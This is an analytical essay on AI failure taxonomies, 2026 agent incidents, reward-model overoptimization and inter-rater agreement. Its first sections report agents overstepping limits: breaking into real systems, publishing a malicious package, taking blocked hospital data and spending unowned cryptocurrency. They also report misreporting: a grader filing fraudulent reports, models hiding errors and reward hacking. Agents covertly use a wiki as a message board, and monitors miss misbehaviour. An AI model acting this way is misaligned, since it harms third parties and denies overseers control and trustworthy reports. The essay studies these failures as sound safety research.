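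Researchers showed separate copies of Mythos 5 each piece of evidence from the incident by itself. The copies judged 79 per cent of it to come from real systems, whereas during the incident the model had clearly done so in its reasoning for about 1 per cent. The researchers also replayed the incident from just before the model committed itself to the malicious package, after editing the trace to make it more obvious that the network was real. The share of replays in which the model acknowledged that the target might be real rose from about 11 to 88 per cent, but the share in which it went outside its permitted environment stayed at about 45 per cent. This suggests that failing to recognise unfamiliar conditions was not the only problem. Only a flat statement that the host was on the public internet reliably kept the model from uploading the package by its original route.

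Anthropic calls this "biased reasoning", meaning the model interprets evidence selectively in ways that justify carrying on. The 2016 list has no category for it. Part of the effect may be momentum, since a reminder of which systems were in scope stopped Mythos 5 in 90 per cent of replays when it was the last thing the model read, but in 40 per cent when it came three turns earlier.

Opus 4.7 failed for a different reason. In its reasoning, it described the company as real but assumed that the exercise permitted the attack. Adding evidence that the company was real made almost no difference. Adding a notice that access was not permitted cut the rate at which the model acted against the company from about 69 to 23 per cent, and most of the remaining actions involved reading without changing anything. Although the two break-ins were very similar and had the same 2016 label, preventing them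 evidently required different information.

### Sorting the OpenAI cases

After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI began to publish cases of its own models misbehaving. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports 19 cases by mid-October, most of them from May or June. In one, a model downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data from a government website that had initially blocked it, and a second model grading the work marked some of the responses correct. In another, a model completed a task using money from a cryptocurrency wallet that its testers had not given it, describing the funds in its reasoning as "effectively abandoned". In the most recent case, on 6 October, a model that OpenAI used as a grader tried to upload fraudulent reports of what it had found.

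*OpenAI Discloses Six New AI Safety Incidents, Rolls Out Formal Reporting Framework* (Kanchwala) describes an earlier batch of incidents in which unreleased models hid errors, misused credentials and communicated across environments. OpenAI has also confirmed that a swarm of its agents targeted a German wiki, and Fortune (2026) reports that the agents used it as a message board.

The table sorts Anthropic's four incidents and five of OpenAI's by the 2016 categories. The placements are an interpretation, not either company's own labels, and several incidents could reasonably fit another category.

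| Incident | Closest 2016 category | Fit |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 attacks a real company | Side effects | Good |
| Early Opus 4.6 breaks in after failing to quit | Side effects | Good, though the broken command was an ordinary bug |
| Mythos 5 publishes a malicious package | Side effects, distribution shift | Partial: neither covers the biased reasoning |
| Research model breaks into a neighbouring system | Side effects, distribution shift | Partial, for the same reason |
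| Model takes hospital data and the grader sometimes approves | Scalable oversight, reward hacking | Good |
| Model spends someone else's cryptocurrency | Side effects | Good |
| Grader tries to upload fraudulent reports | Scalable oversight | Partial: the checker itself misbehaved |
| Models hide their errors | Reward hacking | Good only if hiding them earned a better score |
| Agents use a wiki as a message board | None | All five problems concern one system at a time |

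In the hospital case, the two categories are connected. Developers cannot read everything a model does in training, so they have another model grade it. If the grader misses cheating, the cheating is rewarded and becomes more common. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, whom Forlini quotes, thinks this may have led to the Hugging Face break-in. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" listed reward hacking and the difficulty of checking everything a model does as separate problems, but in 2026 that difficulty seems to have been a cause of reward hacking.

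Safe exploration has no row in the table, but the category was more prescient than that suggests. An agent that learns by trial and error with a live internet connection can do damage while it is learning, unlike a language model that only learns to predict text. Kanchwala reports that the earlier batch of cases arose in training and evaluation. OpenAI has since blocked models from the live internet at both stages, much like keeping a cleaning robot away from electrical outlets until it has learned to mop.

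The wiki is the clearest example of a failure that the categories missed. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" mentions other agents when it discusses remedies for side effects, but none of its five categories would prompt a designer to ask what several hundred copies of the robot might do together. Microsoft's 2025 list of failure modes for agents has much the same gap.

This evidence also supports DeepMind's "assurance" category. Forlini reports that OpenAI learned of three of the four June cases only in August or September. Anthropic's first search, of roughly 141,000 traces, missed the Opus 4.6 incident. When Anthropic later ran one of its monitors on the Mythos 5 trace, the monitor flagged only about 1 per cent of the actions, because the model's written reasoning led it to treat everything as simulated. With the reasoning removed, it flagged about half.

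### A formula for reward hacking

Researchers can name one form of reward hacking and also estimate how much harm to expect from it. Developers often train a language model using a reward model, a second model that predicts which of two answers a person would prefer. The reward model's score is a proxy for what people want. If training pushes this score high enough, the answers start to get worse.

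Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this at OpenAI. Collecting enough human judgments would have been too expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people and called its score the "gold" reward. They then used its scores to train smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, as proxies.

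The simplest way to optimise a proxy is best-of-n sampling, in which the language model writes *n* answers and the developer keeps the one with the highest proxy score. For this method, the true (gold) reward follows

R = d × (α − β × d)

Here *d* is the distance between the selected answers and the model's usual ones. It is the square root of the KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. For best-of-n sampling, the divergence is ln *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*, so *d* is zero for a single answer and grows slowly as *n* rises. The coefficient α is the rate at which true reward increases at first, and β is the strength of the damage. Multiplied out, the formula is α*d* − β*d*². The gain grows in proportion to *d* but the damage grows with *d*², so the damage eventually exceeds the gain.

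Suppose that α is 1 and β is 0.25, values chosen only to make the arithmetic easy.

| Answers to choose from (n) | Distance (d) | Gain (αd) | Damage (βd²) | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.18 | 1.18 | 0.35 | 0.83 |
| 150 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 2.43 | 1.48 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 3.16 | 2.50 | 0.66 |

True reward peaks at *d* = α/2β, which here corresponds to choosing from about 150 answers. The proxy score rises throughout the table, so a developer who watched only the proxy would not notice that true reward falls after that point.

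For reinforcement learning, the formula is

R = d × (α − β × log d)

A logarithm grows more slowly than *d*, so the damage builds more gradually. With α at 1 and β at 0.5, true reward peaks when *d* is about 2.7 and returns to zero at about 7.4. These distances aren't comparable to those in the table, because reinforcement learning covers far more distance than best-of-n sampling for the same improvement. Gao and colleagues add that the formula probably fails very close to the starting point.

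"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" reports an advance test of its best-of-n formula, which is rare in this field. The formula was chosen using results for up to 1,000 answers, and it still predicted well when the experiment was then extended to 60,000. The coefficients also changed smoothly with the size of the reward model, so a developer could estimate the peak for a size that nobody had tried. The estimate would be based on a feature of the design, although it would also depend on earlier measurements of similar models.

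The formula also helps to explain the failure. Gao and colleagues attribute the β term mostly to answers that drift away from those the reward model was trained on. For example, if longer answers were usually better in the training data, the reward model may keep scoring them higher long after the extra words have stopped helping. In the terms of "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", this is reward hacking caused by distribution shift in the reward model, so two of the five categories share a mechanism.

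It also suggests a remedy, collecting new preferences along the way and training a new reward model on them. If a developer uses *k* reward models in turn, each for an equal share of the distance, the formula gives an extra βd × log *k* of true reward. With α at 1, β at 0.5 and a distance of 5, the true reward would be about 0.98 with a single reward model and 2.71 with a switch to a second one halfway. Gao and colleagues derived this from simplifying assumptions and left it for others to test.

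*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) extends the result to methods that train on people's preferences without a separate reward model. The reinforcement learning formula fits these methods too, with half the error of a quadratic curve. Correcting for the length of answers did not prevent overoptimization and may have made it worse, which suggests that length was only one of the features the models exploited. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that Gao and colleagues varied the amount of preference data without finding an explicit law for it. Such a law would help developers decide how many preferences to collect.

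The "gold" reward in the original experiments was itself a model, so the formulas don't account for any gap between its scores and what people want. Gao and colleagues also warned that the formulas might break down once models could actively manipulate the proxy, which they thought the models of 2022 were too weak to do. Claude's guesses about the answer key come fairly close to such manipulation, so the formulas may be least reliable for the agents that caused the incidents of 2026.

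### Too broad to be wrong?

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" has a better claim to have anticipated real failures than most taxonomies, because it defined its categories before the failures occurred. Microsoft, which borrowed two of the categories, has added to its own list as failures appeared. Amodei and colleagues described their five problems in 2016, when, by their account, side effects and reward hacking had received very little study. Most of the incidents in the table fit at least one of the five. Anthropic says that its four incidents "do not represent categorically new failure modes". The blogger thezvi similarly wrote that the failures in OpenAI's account of a misaligned internal model were not "unexpected, exactly". Such remarks are easier to make after the fact, but these can be checked against the 2016 paper.

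The forecast about sophistication and autonomy has been less accurate. Serious accidents did come with autonomous agents and reinforcement learning, as Amodei and colleagues expected. But in Anthropic's simulated hacking exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82 per cent of runs, while the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so in 31 and 33 per cent. An automated tester was trying to provoke the models, so all these rates are probably too high. The drop still suggests that misbehaviour depends on a model's training as well as its capability. Anthropic thinks it made Mythos 5 worse by leaving out some training tasks that teach a model to respect limits.

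The categories are so broad that they are hard to contradict. Almost any damage an agent does while pursuing a task counts as a side effect. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" did not predict that any given system would fail, so a system that behaves well does not count as a false alarm, and researchers cannot score the list as they scored SHERPA. Distribution shift is a partial exception, because researchers can statistically forecast a model's accuracy on new data. The categories do have some limits, since the wiki case did not fit them.

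The categories' vagueness about where and when failures occur is more serious. An engineer at Anthropic in 2025 who had checked a hacking exercise against the 2016 list would have asked, under side effects, what the model could damage. The engineer would have answered "nothing", because the exercise supposedly had no internet connection. The list would not have prompted the engineer to ask what the model would do if it could neither finish the task nor give up.

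According to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic admit rogue AI agents did more than first thought*, both companies partly blamed their agents' behavior on tasks that were too hard or impossible. Anthropic replayed the research model's run after adding only an instruction that it could end the task without penalty if it had a valid reason. In every replay, the model quit within four turns of finding its target gone. Anthropic's pre-release tests now include a hacking exercise that has no permitted solution and gives mixed signals about whether it is real, which they had never included before.

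## Do independent raters put the same failure in the same category?

Claude Mythos 5's malicious package fits both "side effects" and "distribution shift", and two careful readers of the trace could easily choose differently. Disagreements like this make predictions hard to test. Suppose a designer predicts that a new coding agent will often hack its reward, and two engineers later read the same 100 traces. If one finds 30 cases and the other finds five, nobody knows whether the prediction was right. Researchers who tested SHERPA and TAFEI on a vending machine largely avoided this problem, because an observer can see a buyer press the wrong button. Applying most machine learning categories takes more interpretation, so researchers have to establish how consistently raters label failures before they can say what the categories predict.

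### Correcting for chance

The simplest measure of consistency is the share of cases that two raters put in the same category. When one category is very common, this share overstates how consistent the raters are.

Suppose two analysts sort 100 incidents into accidents and attacks. Each labels 80 as accidents and 20 as attacks. They agree on 70 of the accidents and 10 of the attacks, so their raw agreement is 80 per cent. But if they had assigned the same numbers of labels at random, both would have said "accident" in about 64 cases (0.8 × 0.8) and "attack" in about 4 (0.2 × 0.2), so they would have agreed about 68 per cent of the time by chance.

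Cohen's kappa, which Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means the agreement expected by chance, and a negative value means less agreement than chance. For the two analysts, kappa is (0.80 − 0.68) ÷ (1 − 0.68), or 0.375. If each had instead found 50 accidents and 50 attacks, chance agreement would be 50 per cent, and the same raw agreement of 80 per cent would give a kappa of 0.6.

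### Half the failures fit two categories

Beesetty (2026), in *Agreeing on the Answer but Not the Reason*, began by trying to measure how language models go wrong in school mathematics. Twelve models solved word problems in eleven languages, which gave 2,316 usable records. Claude Sonnet 5, itself one of the twelve, then acted as an inspector. It read each question, the official answer and the model's working, decided whether the answer was right, and quoted any evidence it found for three kinds of failure:

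- **Compositional collapse:** the model notices a required part of the problem, then drops or misuses it.
- **Reasoning drift:** the early steps are correct, but a later one introduces an error that spreads.
- **Format instability:** the answer breaks a required layout.

Failures with no evidence for any of these went into a residual category.

The definitions of collapse and drift overlap. A model's answer might mention that a taxi's rate changes after five miles and then apply the first rate to the whole trip. This is collapse because the answer includes a detail and then ignores it, but it is also drift because the answer starts correctly and goes wrong later. The inspector found evidence for more than one category in 775 of the 1,546 failures (50.1 per cent), and nearly all of these combined collapse and drift.

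Beesetty's program gave each failure a single label by checking the categories in a fixed order and stopping at the first match. It checked for collapse first, and collapse was the most common failure in all twelve models. When Beesetty had the program check for drift first, drift became the most common failure in eleven of them. Across the six possible orders, collapse accounted for between 26.4 and 76.4 per cent of failures, although the models' answers and the inspector's notes never changed.

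Beesetty withdrew the claim that collapse was the dominant failure. The share of failures with any evidence of collapse is a better figure to report because it does not depend on the order. It ranged from 50 to 90 per cent across models.

Any organisation that records one label per failure could have the same problem. For example, if hospital staff ticked the first box that applied, they would record the failure of the X-ray model that relied on a scanner's mark as either distribution shift or incomplete testing, depending on which box came first on the form.

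### Native speakers against the inspector

Beesetty then asked native speakers, one for each language, to judge 179 of the transcripts. They agreed almost completely with the inspector on whether the answer was right (kappa 0.932). For the 142 answers they judged wrong, they also decided whether the model had noticed a key detail and then dropped or misused it.

| | Speaker finds collapse | Speaker finds no collapse |
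|---|---|---|
| **Inspector finds collapse** | 38 | 56 |
| **Inspector finds no collapse** | 14 | 34 |

The inspector and the speakers agreed on 72 of the 142 cases, or 50.7 per cent. Given how often each of them found collapse, they would have agreed on 45.7 per cent by chance, so kappa is only 0.093.

To check whether "collapse" is too vague for anyone to apply, Beesetty had a second native speaker of each language label the same 142 answers without seeing the first labels. The second group marked 21 of them "unclear". On the other 121, the two groups agreed with each other at 0.659, while neither agreed with the inspector at more than 0.094. Counting every "unclear" as a "no" barely changes the agreement between the groups, and counting every one as a "yes" lowers it to 0.467.

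People could therefore apply the category fairly consistently, at least with the instructions they had. Both groups read the same definition and example, which may have led them to interpret the category in the same narrow way.

DeepSeek-V4-Pro, used as a second automated judge with the inspector's original prompt, agreed with the inspector at 0.333 but with each group of people at less than 0.1. A researcher who compared only the two models would have seen modest agreement and had no reason to suspect that both applied the category differently from people.

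### A rewritten prompt and some missing spots

The inspector and the native speakers had slightly different instructions. The inspector's definition covered details that a model had "noticed or invented", while the speakers' covered only noticed details. The speakers answered one yes-or-no question, but the inspector had to look for evidence of every failure in every transcript, which may encourage a judge to find some. Only the speakers had an example. The inspector was also explicitly told to judge each transcript against the official answer.

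Beesetty gave the same model the speakers' instructions word for word. On the 106 answers that everyone gave a definite label, the model's agreement with the second group of speakers rose from 0.147 to 0.636, close to the agreement between the two groups of people. Its agreement with its own earlier labels was only 0.197. The experiment changed all four things at once, so we can't tell which of them mattered most.

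The questions also contained a translation error. The inspector had found collapse 1.81 times as often as the first group of speakers, and much of the excess came from two problems about puppies. In English, each of one owner's dogs has "13 puppies with spots", but the Bengali and Chinese translations don't mention the spots. The official answer is that 801 of 900 puppies have spots, or 89 per cent, but a reader of either translation should conclude that 99 do, or 11 per cent.

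None of the twelve models gave the official answer to these problems in Bengali or Chinese. The inspector blamed collapse in 27 of the 32 sampled cases, while the two groups of speakers blamed it in four and eight. One reviewer noted, unprompted, that the model had counted the puppies as unspotted because the text never mentioned spots. The inspector had no category for a faulty question, so it counted a translator's omission as a failure of reasoning.

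Without that round of problems, the inspector found collapse only 1.17 times as often as the speakers, but kappa rose only to 0.180. The bad translations therefore explain much of the inflated count but little of the disagreement over individual answers. In an early sample covering six languages, the totals were close, with the inspector finding collapse in 62.1 per cent of failures and the speakers in 58.6 per cent, yet kappa was just 0.280.

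These results concern one category, one inspector and eight templates for school problems. Each language had one reviewer per round, and Beesetty was the first reviewer for Telugu. Other taxonomies may well do better. But anyone who publishes a ranking of failure types could reverse the order of the checks with almost no extra work.

### Subtle errors in compressed models

People agreed much better in *Silent Failures in Quantized LLM Reasoning* (Oladri, Priya and Wu, 2026), which examines whether quantization changes the reasoning behind a language model's answers. Quantization compresses a model by storing each parameter less precisely, which saves memory. It lowered accuracy by at most 3.1 percentage points. A language model sorted 30,000 answers into six categories. Two people independently labelled 300 answers, and the researchers compared two automated judges on another 600.

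| Category | Meaning | Two people (kappa) | Two automated judges (raw agreement) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No failure | Right answer, sound steps | 0.852 | 90.3% |
| Hollow convergence | Right answer, missing or uncheckable steps | 0.723 | 82.2% |
| Shortcut collapse | Wrong answer after skipping necessary steps | 1.000 | 80.6% |
| Premise hijacking | Accepts a false assumption, then reasons correctly | 1.000 | 38.8% |
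| Overcounting | Reaches the right result, then keeps calculating | 1.000 | 7.7% |
| Confidence snowballing | One early error spreads through otherwise sound steps | 1.000 | 0.0% |

Overall agreement between the two raters was high, with a kappa of 0.906. All 21 disagreements were about whether a correct answer showed enough working, which is a matter of degree.

The automated judges agreed on 71.3 per cent of answers but disagreed badly on the last three categories. The figures for overcounting and snowballing come from only 13 and 36 answers, though chance is unlikely to explain agreement on none of the 36. Oladri and colleagues suggest that a judge has to notice something subtle in these cases, but that can't be the whole explanation, since people had no difficulty with them. The definitions may also overlap, leaving a judge with no rule for choosing between them. For example, a model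 that accepts a false assumption and reasons correctly from it has also let an early error spread through otherwise sound steps.

This affects one of the main results. In the smallest model, compression apparently cut confidence snowballing from 15.8 per cent to almost nothing, while shortcut collapse rose from 44 to 78 per cent of wrong answers. The model's reasoning may well have changed, but the fall in snowballing is weak evidence of how, because the two judges never assigned that category to the same answer. Oladri and colleagues mark snowballing and overcounting as less reliable throughout.

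### Incident databases

The raters in both experiments could read the model's full working, whereas people who maintain public databases of AI incidents usually have only news stories, lawsuits and company statements.

In *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice*, Jiao, Chen and colleagues (2026) coded 1,331 incidents that involved children, drawn from three such databases. Two members of the team labelled the incidents independently, and the researchers measured agreement on a random sample of 150 using Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance much as kappa does but can handle missing labels and more than two raters. Alpha was 0.73 for the type of harm and 0.67 for the failure mode. By convention, a value above 0.80 supports firm conclusions and one between 0.67 and 0.80 supports only tentative ones, so the failure-mode labels barely support even tentative conclusions. Jiao and colleagues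 treat every finding that depends on those labels as provisional.

The coders had particular trouble separating improper use from malicious use, which depends on what the user intended. They also had to choose one primary failure mode per incident. In one case, a school's weapons detector mistook a bag of crisps for a gun, and armed police handcuffed a student. The coders recorded an unreliable model, but they could reasonably have recorded the lack of any human check before the police responded. Jiao and colleagues themselves say the procedure around the model made an ordinary error serious. A designer who saw only the label would probably work on the detector rather than the procedure.

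Raters do not always agree on whether an incident belongs in a count. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, asked people whether incidents matched a precisely worded question. Average kappa was 0.56 for a question about injuries and damage involving self-driving cars and 0.68 for one about chatbots, with only three or four raters for each. For both questions, raters agreed more about whether the harmful event happened than about whether it involved the kind of person or system the question specified.

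Some databases have no agreement figure. In *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026), a second reviewer checked all 487 records but could see the existing labels, so the researchers rightly decline to report one. They flag 113 records in which the agent's causal role is debatable. Depending on how those cases are resolved, the share of agent-caused records with real harm could be between 27 and 42 per cent.

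Lambros and Wilson (2026), in *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)*, used three language models to sort 6,639 reports into categories from OWASP, a software security organisation. Human checks suggested that 93 per cent of the "prompt injection" labels were correct, compared with 13 per cent of the labels for weaknesses in embeddings, the numerical codes that many systems use to look up documents.

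A statistical correction can account for a known error rate, but it doesn't help when a failure has no single right category. For example, a deepfake video of a politician is misinformation, the use of AI as a weapon, and a way to use video to get past safety filters. OWASP's working list had a separate category for each, and Lambros and Wilson found that neither people nor models could reliably tell the three categories apart.

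Editors of the AI Incident Database have tried to improve consistency with clearer definitions and examples. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) concludes that variation between annotators can be "reduced but not removed". Some facts are also unavailable. A company may never have recorded its system's inputs, or may have lost the records, and nobody can rerun the event without the AI to see whether the harm would still have happened.

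Annotators can record how sure they are of their classifications. *A taxonomic system for failure cause analysis of open source AI incidents* (2022) has them mark each entry as known or potential. The first 41 incidents averaged 3.78 technical causes each, and about half of all the entries were marked potential. Choosing a single cause for each incident would have hidden most of that uncertainty.

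### When raters agree about causes

Much of this evidence suggests that raters agree on visible symptoms but disagree on hidden causes. In *CooperBench* (2026), human experts agreed with an automated annotator on 48 of 50 failures it sorted by symptom. Beesetty's raters could check a number against the official answer but had to infer why the model got it wrong.

The pattern has exceptions. Harms can also be hard to classify, especially intangible ones. When three people applied the scheme in *Practice-Informed, Practice-Ready* (2024) to five security incidents, they differed most on harm, partly because two of them had less background in the subject. Engineers sometimes agree closely on causes. *Why Does the LLM Stop Computing* (2026) sorts problems that users reported with open-source models into 33 symptoms and 27 root causes, and its coders' agreement scores were above 0.92 for both.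 *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (2025) reports a kappa of 0.89 for the root causes of failures in a working AI service, though it used only four broad categories and 31 incidents.

Both of these successes followed careful preparation. The coders of user-reported problems practised on 50 cases and had a guide with examples of borderline ones. The engineers revised their rulebook after a trial round of labelling. The coders also worked from the full record of each problem, which often includes error messages and the eventual fix. These details can reveal a cause that the user couldn't see.

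Wider categories can also raise agreement, but they give a designer less information. Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, let three annotators give several labels to each of 200 failed debates between AI agents. They measured overlap with the Jaccard index, which divides the number of labels two raters share by the number either of them used. The overlap was 0.82 for six broad categories and 0.73 for narrower ones. The index does not correct for chance, so some of this overlap is likely to be accidental, especially for failures to recover from an error, which appeared in 94.9 per cent of all the failed debates studied. *Repair or Resample?* (2026) corrected for chance and found agreement of 0.62 on the main category of failure.

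Perfect agreement between raters doesn't guarantee that a label is useful. In *Evaluation Blindness* (2026), the author and an independent annotator agreed on all 20 incidents. Two of these involved legal advice or citations that a model had made up. The taxonomy had one class for made-up content and another for the resulting legal liability, and both raters chose liability. An engineer who wanted to stop a model from inventing citations would have looked for these cases in the first class.

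A scheme based on mechanism therefore needs to state what evidence would justify each label. For example, to check whether an image model recognises sheep by the green hillsides behind them, a developer could paste the same sheep onto a hillside and a beach. If the scheme assigned the label "relies on background" whenever the model's answer changed with the background, raters would have little reason to disagree. But someone would have to run that experiment for each failure, and newspaper reports almost never include one.

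## Does knowing the category of a failure show how to repair it?

Engineers who agree that an agent ignored another agent's message still have to decide what to change. The most direct tests of whether such a label helps them involve multi-agent systems, in which several language models with different roles share a task. *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) presents a taxonomy of these systems' failures, the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy (MAST), and tests some repairs.

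### Fourteen ways for a team of models to fail

Cemri and colleagues wanted to know why teams of models often do little better than a single agent. One of the systems they studied, ChatDev, imitates a software company. One model plays the chief executive, others play programmers and reviewers, and they exchange messages until one of them declares the program finished.

*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* derives its failure categories from about 150 traces rather than from an existing list. Annotators described what went wrong in each trace, then compared, merged and split the descriptions until further traces added nothing new. Three annotators then labelled 15 traces independently and revised the definitions where they disagreed, which brought kappa, a measure of agreement, to 0.88. That is high, but the sample was small and the process was designed to produce agreement. The paper's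 later version comes with more than 1,600 annotated traces from seven frameworks. A language model labelled most of these traces.

| Group | Failure mode | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| System design | Disobeying the task specification | The result breaks a stated requirement |
| System design | Disobeying the role specification | An agent does another agent's job |
| System design | Step repetition | An agent repeats a step it has already finished |
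| System design | Loss of conversation history | An agent loses track of recent messages |
| System design | Unaware of termination conditions | The agents carry on when they should stop |
| Misalignment between agents | Conversation reset | The discussion starts again for no good reason |
| Misalignment between agents | Failure to ask for clarification | An agent proceeds with unclear or missing information |
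| Misalignment between agents | Task derailment | The work drifts away from the objective |
| Misalignment between agents | Information withholding | An agent does not pass on something another needs |
| Misalignment between agents | Ignoring another agent's input | An agent receives useful advice and doesn't use it |
| Misalignment between agents | Reasoning-action mismatch | An agent's action does not follow from its written reasoning |
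| Task verification | Premature termination | The agents stop before the task is done |
| Task verification | No or incomplete verification | Nobody checks the result properly |
| Task verification | Incorrect verification | A check passes a faulty result |

Most of these modes are phenotypes, meaning they describe the observed behavior without identifying its cause. An agent may repeat a step because it has lost the earlier messages, because nobody told it when to stop, or because a tool keeps returning the same error. The first two causes are also modes on the list.

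### The repairs Cemri and colleagues tried

Cemri and colleagues changed two systems as the taxonomy suggested. In ChatDev, junior agents sometimes ended a discussion too early, so the first repair rewrote the role instructions to let only the senior agent end it. The second turned the workflow into a loop that finished only when the agent playing the chief technology officer confirmed that the program had passed review. In AG2, a framework they used for mathematics problems, the first repair expanded the prompt with a section on checking the answer. The second replaced the original pair of agents with a problem solver, a coder and a verifier.

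| System and task | Before | Better instructions | New team structure |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatDev, 32 small programs | 25.0% | 34.4% | 40.6% |
| ChatDev, short programming exercises | 89.6% | 90.3% | 91.5% |
| AG2 with GPT-4, 200 maths problems | 84.75% | 89.75% | 85.5% |
| AG2 with GPT-4o, same problems | 84.25% | 89.0% | 88.8% |

The largest gain was on the small programs, where five more of the 32 succeeded but 19 still failed. The new AG2 team improved results with GPT-4o but made almost no difference with GPT-4, so whether a repair works for a given category can depend on the model. Cemri and colleagues regard these repairs as tactical and think reliable systems will need deeper changes to how agents communicate and check each other's work.

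The labels were a poor measure of whether a repair had worked. When the better prompt raised AG2's accuracy, the number of labelled failures in its traces also rose. Successful runs contain labelled failures too, because a label marks something that looks wrong in a trace, which may not be what made the task fail. A developer who only counted labels might have thrown out a useful prompt.

There was also no comparison with engineers who read the same traces without a taxonomy. Someone might well have thought of making the reviewer stricter without one.

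### Lucky reruns

An agent's success after a repair is only weak evidence that the repair worked, because the same system can behave differently each time it runs.

*Repair or Resample?*, a study from August 2026, measured how unstable the outcomes are. The researchers took 54 successful runs and repeated each task three times without changing anything. Of the 162 new runs, 85 failed, and 39 of the 54 tasks failed at least once, even though the model's temperature, which controls how randomly it picks words, was set to zero.

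Luck can also make advice look effective. If a system succeeds at a task one time in five, three retries will produce at least one success about 49 per cent of the time (1 − 0.8³), even if advice given between tries has no effect. A developer who gave advice and saw the system succeed on the third try would probably credit the advice.

A system can give a correct answer even when its fault has not been repaired. In one task, agents had to work out how often it had snowed in Chicago on New Year's Eve from 2014 to 2023, but the web pages they retrieved did not contain the weather records. With two of the retry methods, the system reported that it could not determine the rate. In a plain rerun, it correctly answered 30 per cent but acknowledged that it had relied on general historical patterns. The benchmark counted this as a success, although the system still could not find the records.

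### Replaying a run up to the fault

To separate repair from luck, the researchers built SymTrace, which holds the early part of a run fixed and changes only what follows. It works in four steps:

1. During the original run, SymTrace records every request to a model or a tool, every reply, and their order.
2. To replay the run, it restarts the system on the same task. Each time the system makes a request, SymTrace checks that the request matches the recorded one and returns the recorded reply. If they don't match, the replay stops.
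3. At the chosen step, it adds a repair instruction to the request and sends it to the real model.
4. The rest of the run is live, so the agents can take a different course.

This is like resuming a chess game from its position at move 12. The opening is already fixed, so a better opening can't explain what happens next.

The method has limits. If an agent posted a comment on a website before the chosen step, the replay returns the recorded message that the post succeeded, but it doesn't put the comment back on the site. In 71 per cent of cases, the replay also reused only two or three recorded steps. Without a repair, replays reproduced the original failure 80.78 per cent of the time, compared with 67.97 per cent for complete reruns, and the difference was larger when there were more recorded steps to reuse.

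### 536 failures and one chance to fix each

The researchers gave 200 web tasks, such as working out a refund from a shop's order history, to three multi-agent frameworks: AG2, CrewAI and Magentic-One. All three used the same language model. Of the 600 runs, 536 failed, and these make up the SymFail dataset. For each failure, human annotators marked the categories that applied and the earliest step at which someone could have intervened.

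The four categories come from MAST. Each has a repair signal, which is a short description of what to point out to the agent and what to ask for.

| Category | Source in MAST | Repair signal |
|---|---|---|
| Task-constraint violation | Disobeying the task specification | Point out the constraint and ask for an alternative that respects it |
| Repeated or stalled progress | Step repetition; unaware of termination conditions | Point out the repetition and ask for an action that makes progress |
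| Unresolved runtime condition | Failure to ask for clarification; task derailment; also execution errors | Point out the unresolved problem and require a solution before continuing |
| Plan-action-outcome inconsistency | Reasoning-action mismatch | Set out the plan, the action and the result, and ask for a decision that reconciles them |

None of MAST's three verification modes appears here, although a stricter final check had produced the largest gain in ChatDev.

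In the targeted method, a program checks each step against simple rules for the four categories. For example, revisiting a web address suggests stalled progress, and an error message or timeout suggests an unresolved runtime condition. A language model then confirms or rejects each suspected failure. At the first step with a high enough score, SymTrace replays the run and adds an instruction that names the categories and gives the evidence from the trace.

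This method had one chance per failure. Each of the three whole-task methods could try up to three times.

| Method | Information or instruction added | Attempts | Failures repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted intervention | The suspicious step, its categories and the evidence | 1 | 20.15% |
| Complete rerun | A request to solve the task from scratch | Up to 3 | 6.90% |
| Self-reflection | The old answer and a request to consider what was wrong | Up to 3 | 4.29% |
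| Critic | The old answer and general advice to check it | Up to 3 | 3.73% |
| Random step | A general request to correct any issue at that step | 1 | 3.73% |
| Last step | The same general request | 1 | 1.31% |

The targeted method did best in all three frameworks. Asking the system to reflect on its answer or giving it general criticism worked no better than starting again, so a comparison with a plain rerun is needed to show that feedback caused a gain. With these two methods, however, the system was given only its old answer, and without the trace it could hardly find the step where it went wrong. In the whole-task prompts, agents were also told to give only a final answer and a note on what evidence would be needed, which may have discouraged them from gathering that evidence.

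### Is it the category or the location?

The targeted method gives the system both the location and the type of the problem. The random-step control shows that replaying a run and intervening at an arbitrary step is not enough. But that control also received a general instruction instead of a specific diagnosis, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the location from the effect of the diagnosis.

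| | General instruction | Instruction with categories and evidence |
|---|---|---|
| **Random step** | 3.73% | Not tested |
| **Suspicious step** | Not tested | 20.15% |

The researchers acknowledge that they can't say how much of the gain comes from naming the category and how much from locating the step. Testing a general instruction at the suspicious step would largely answer this. Another good control would name the wrong category at the right step. If that worked as well as naming the right category, the category would be adding nothing.

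A replay from the suspicious step with no instruction would also show how many of the repairs happened by chance. The study's unguided replays come close to this, and about 19 per cent of them did not repeat the original failure. But the researchers scored these replays on whether the original failure recurred, and a run can avoid that failure and still fail in a different way.

Some details suggest that the category's name contributes little. The annotators gave each failure an average of 2.77 of the four categories. Plan-action-outcome inconsistency applied to 466 of the 536 failures (87 per cent), so that label can't narrow down the remedy very far. The instruction also uses the same template for all four categories, with the names and the evidence filled in. Telling an agent that it has opened the same page twice without finding any coordinates probably helps it more than the words "stalled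 progress" do.

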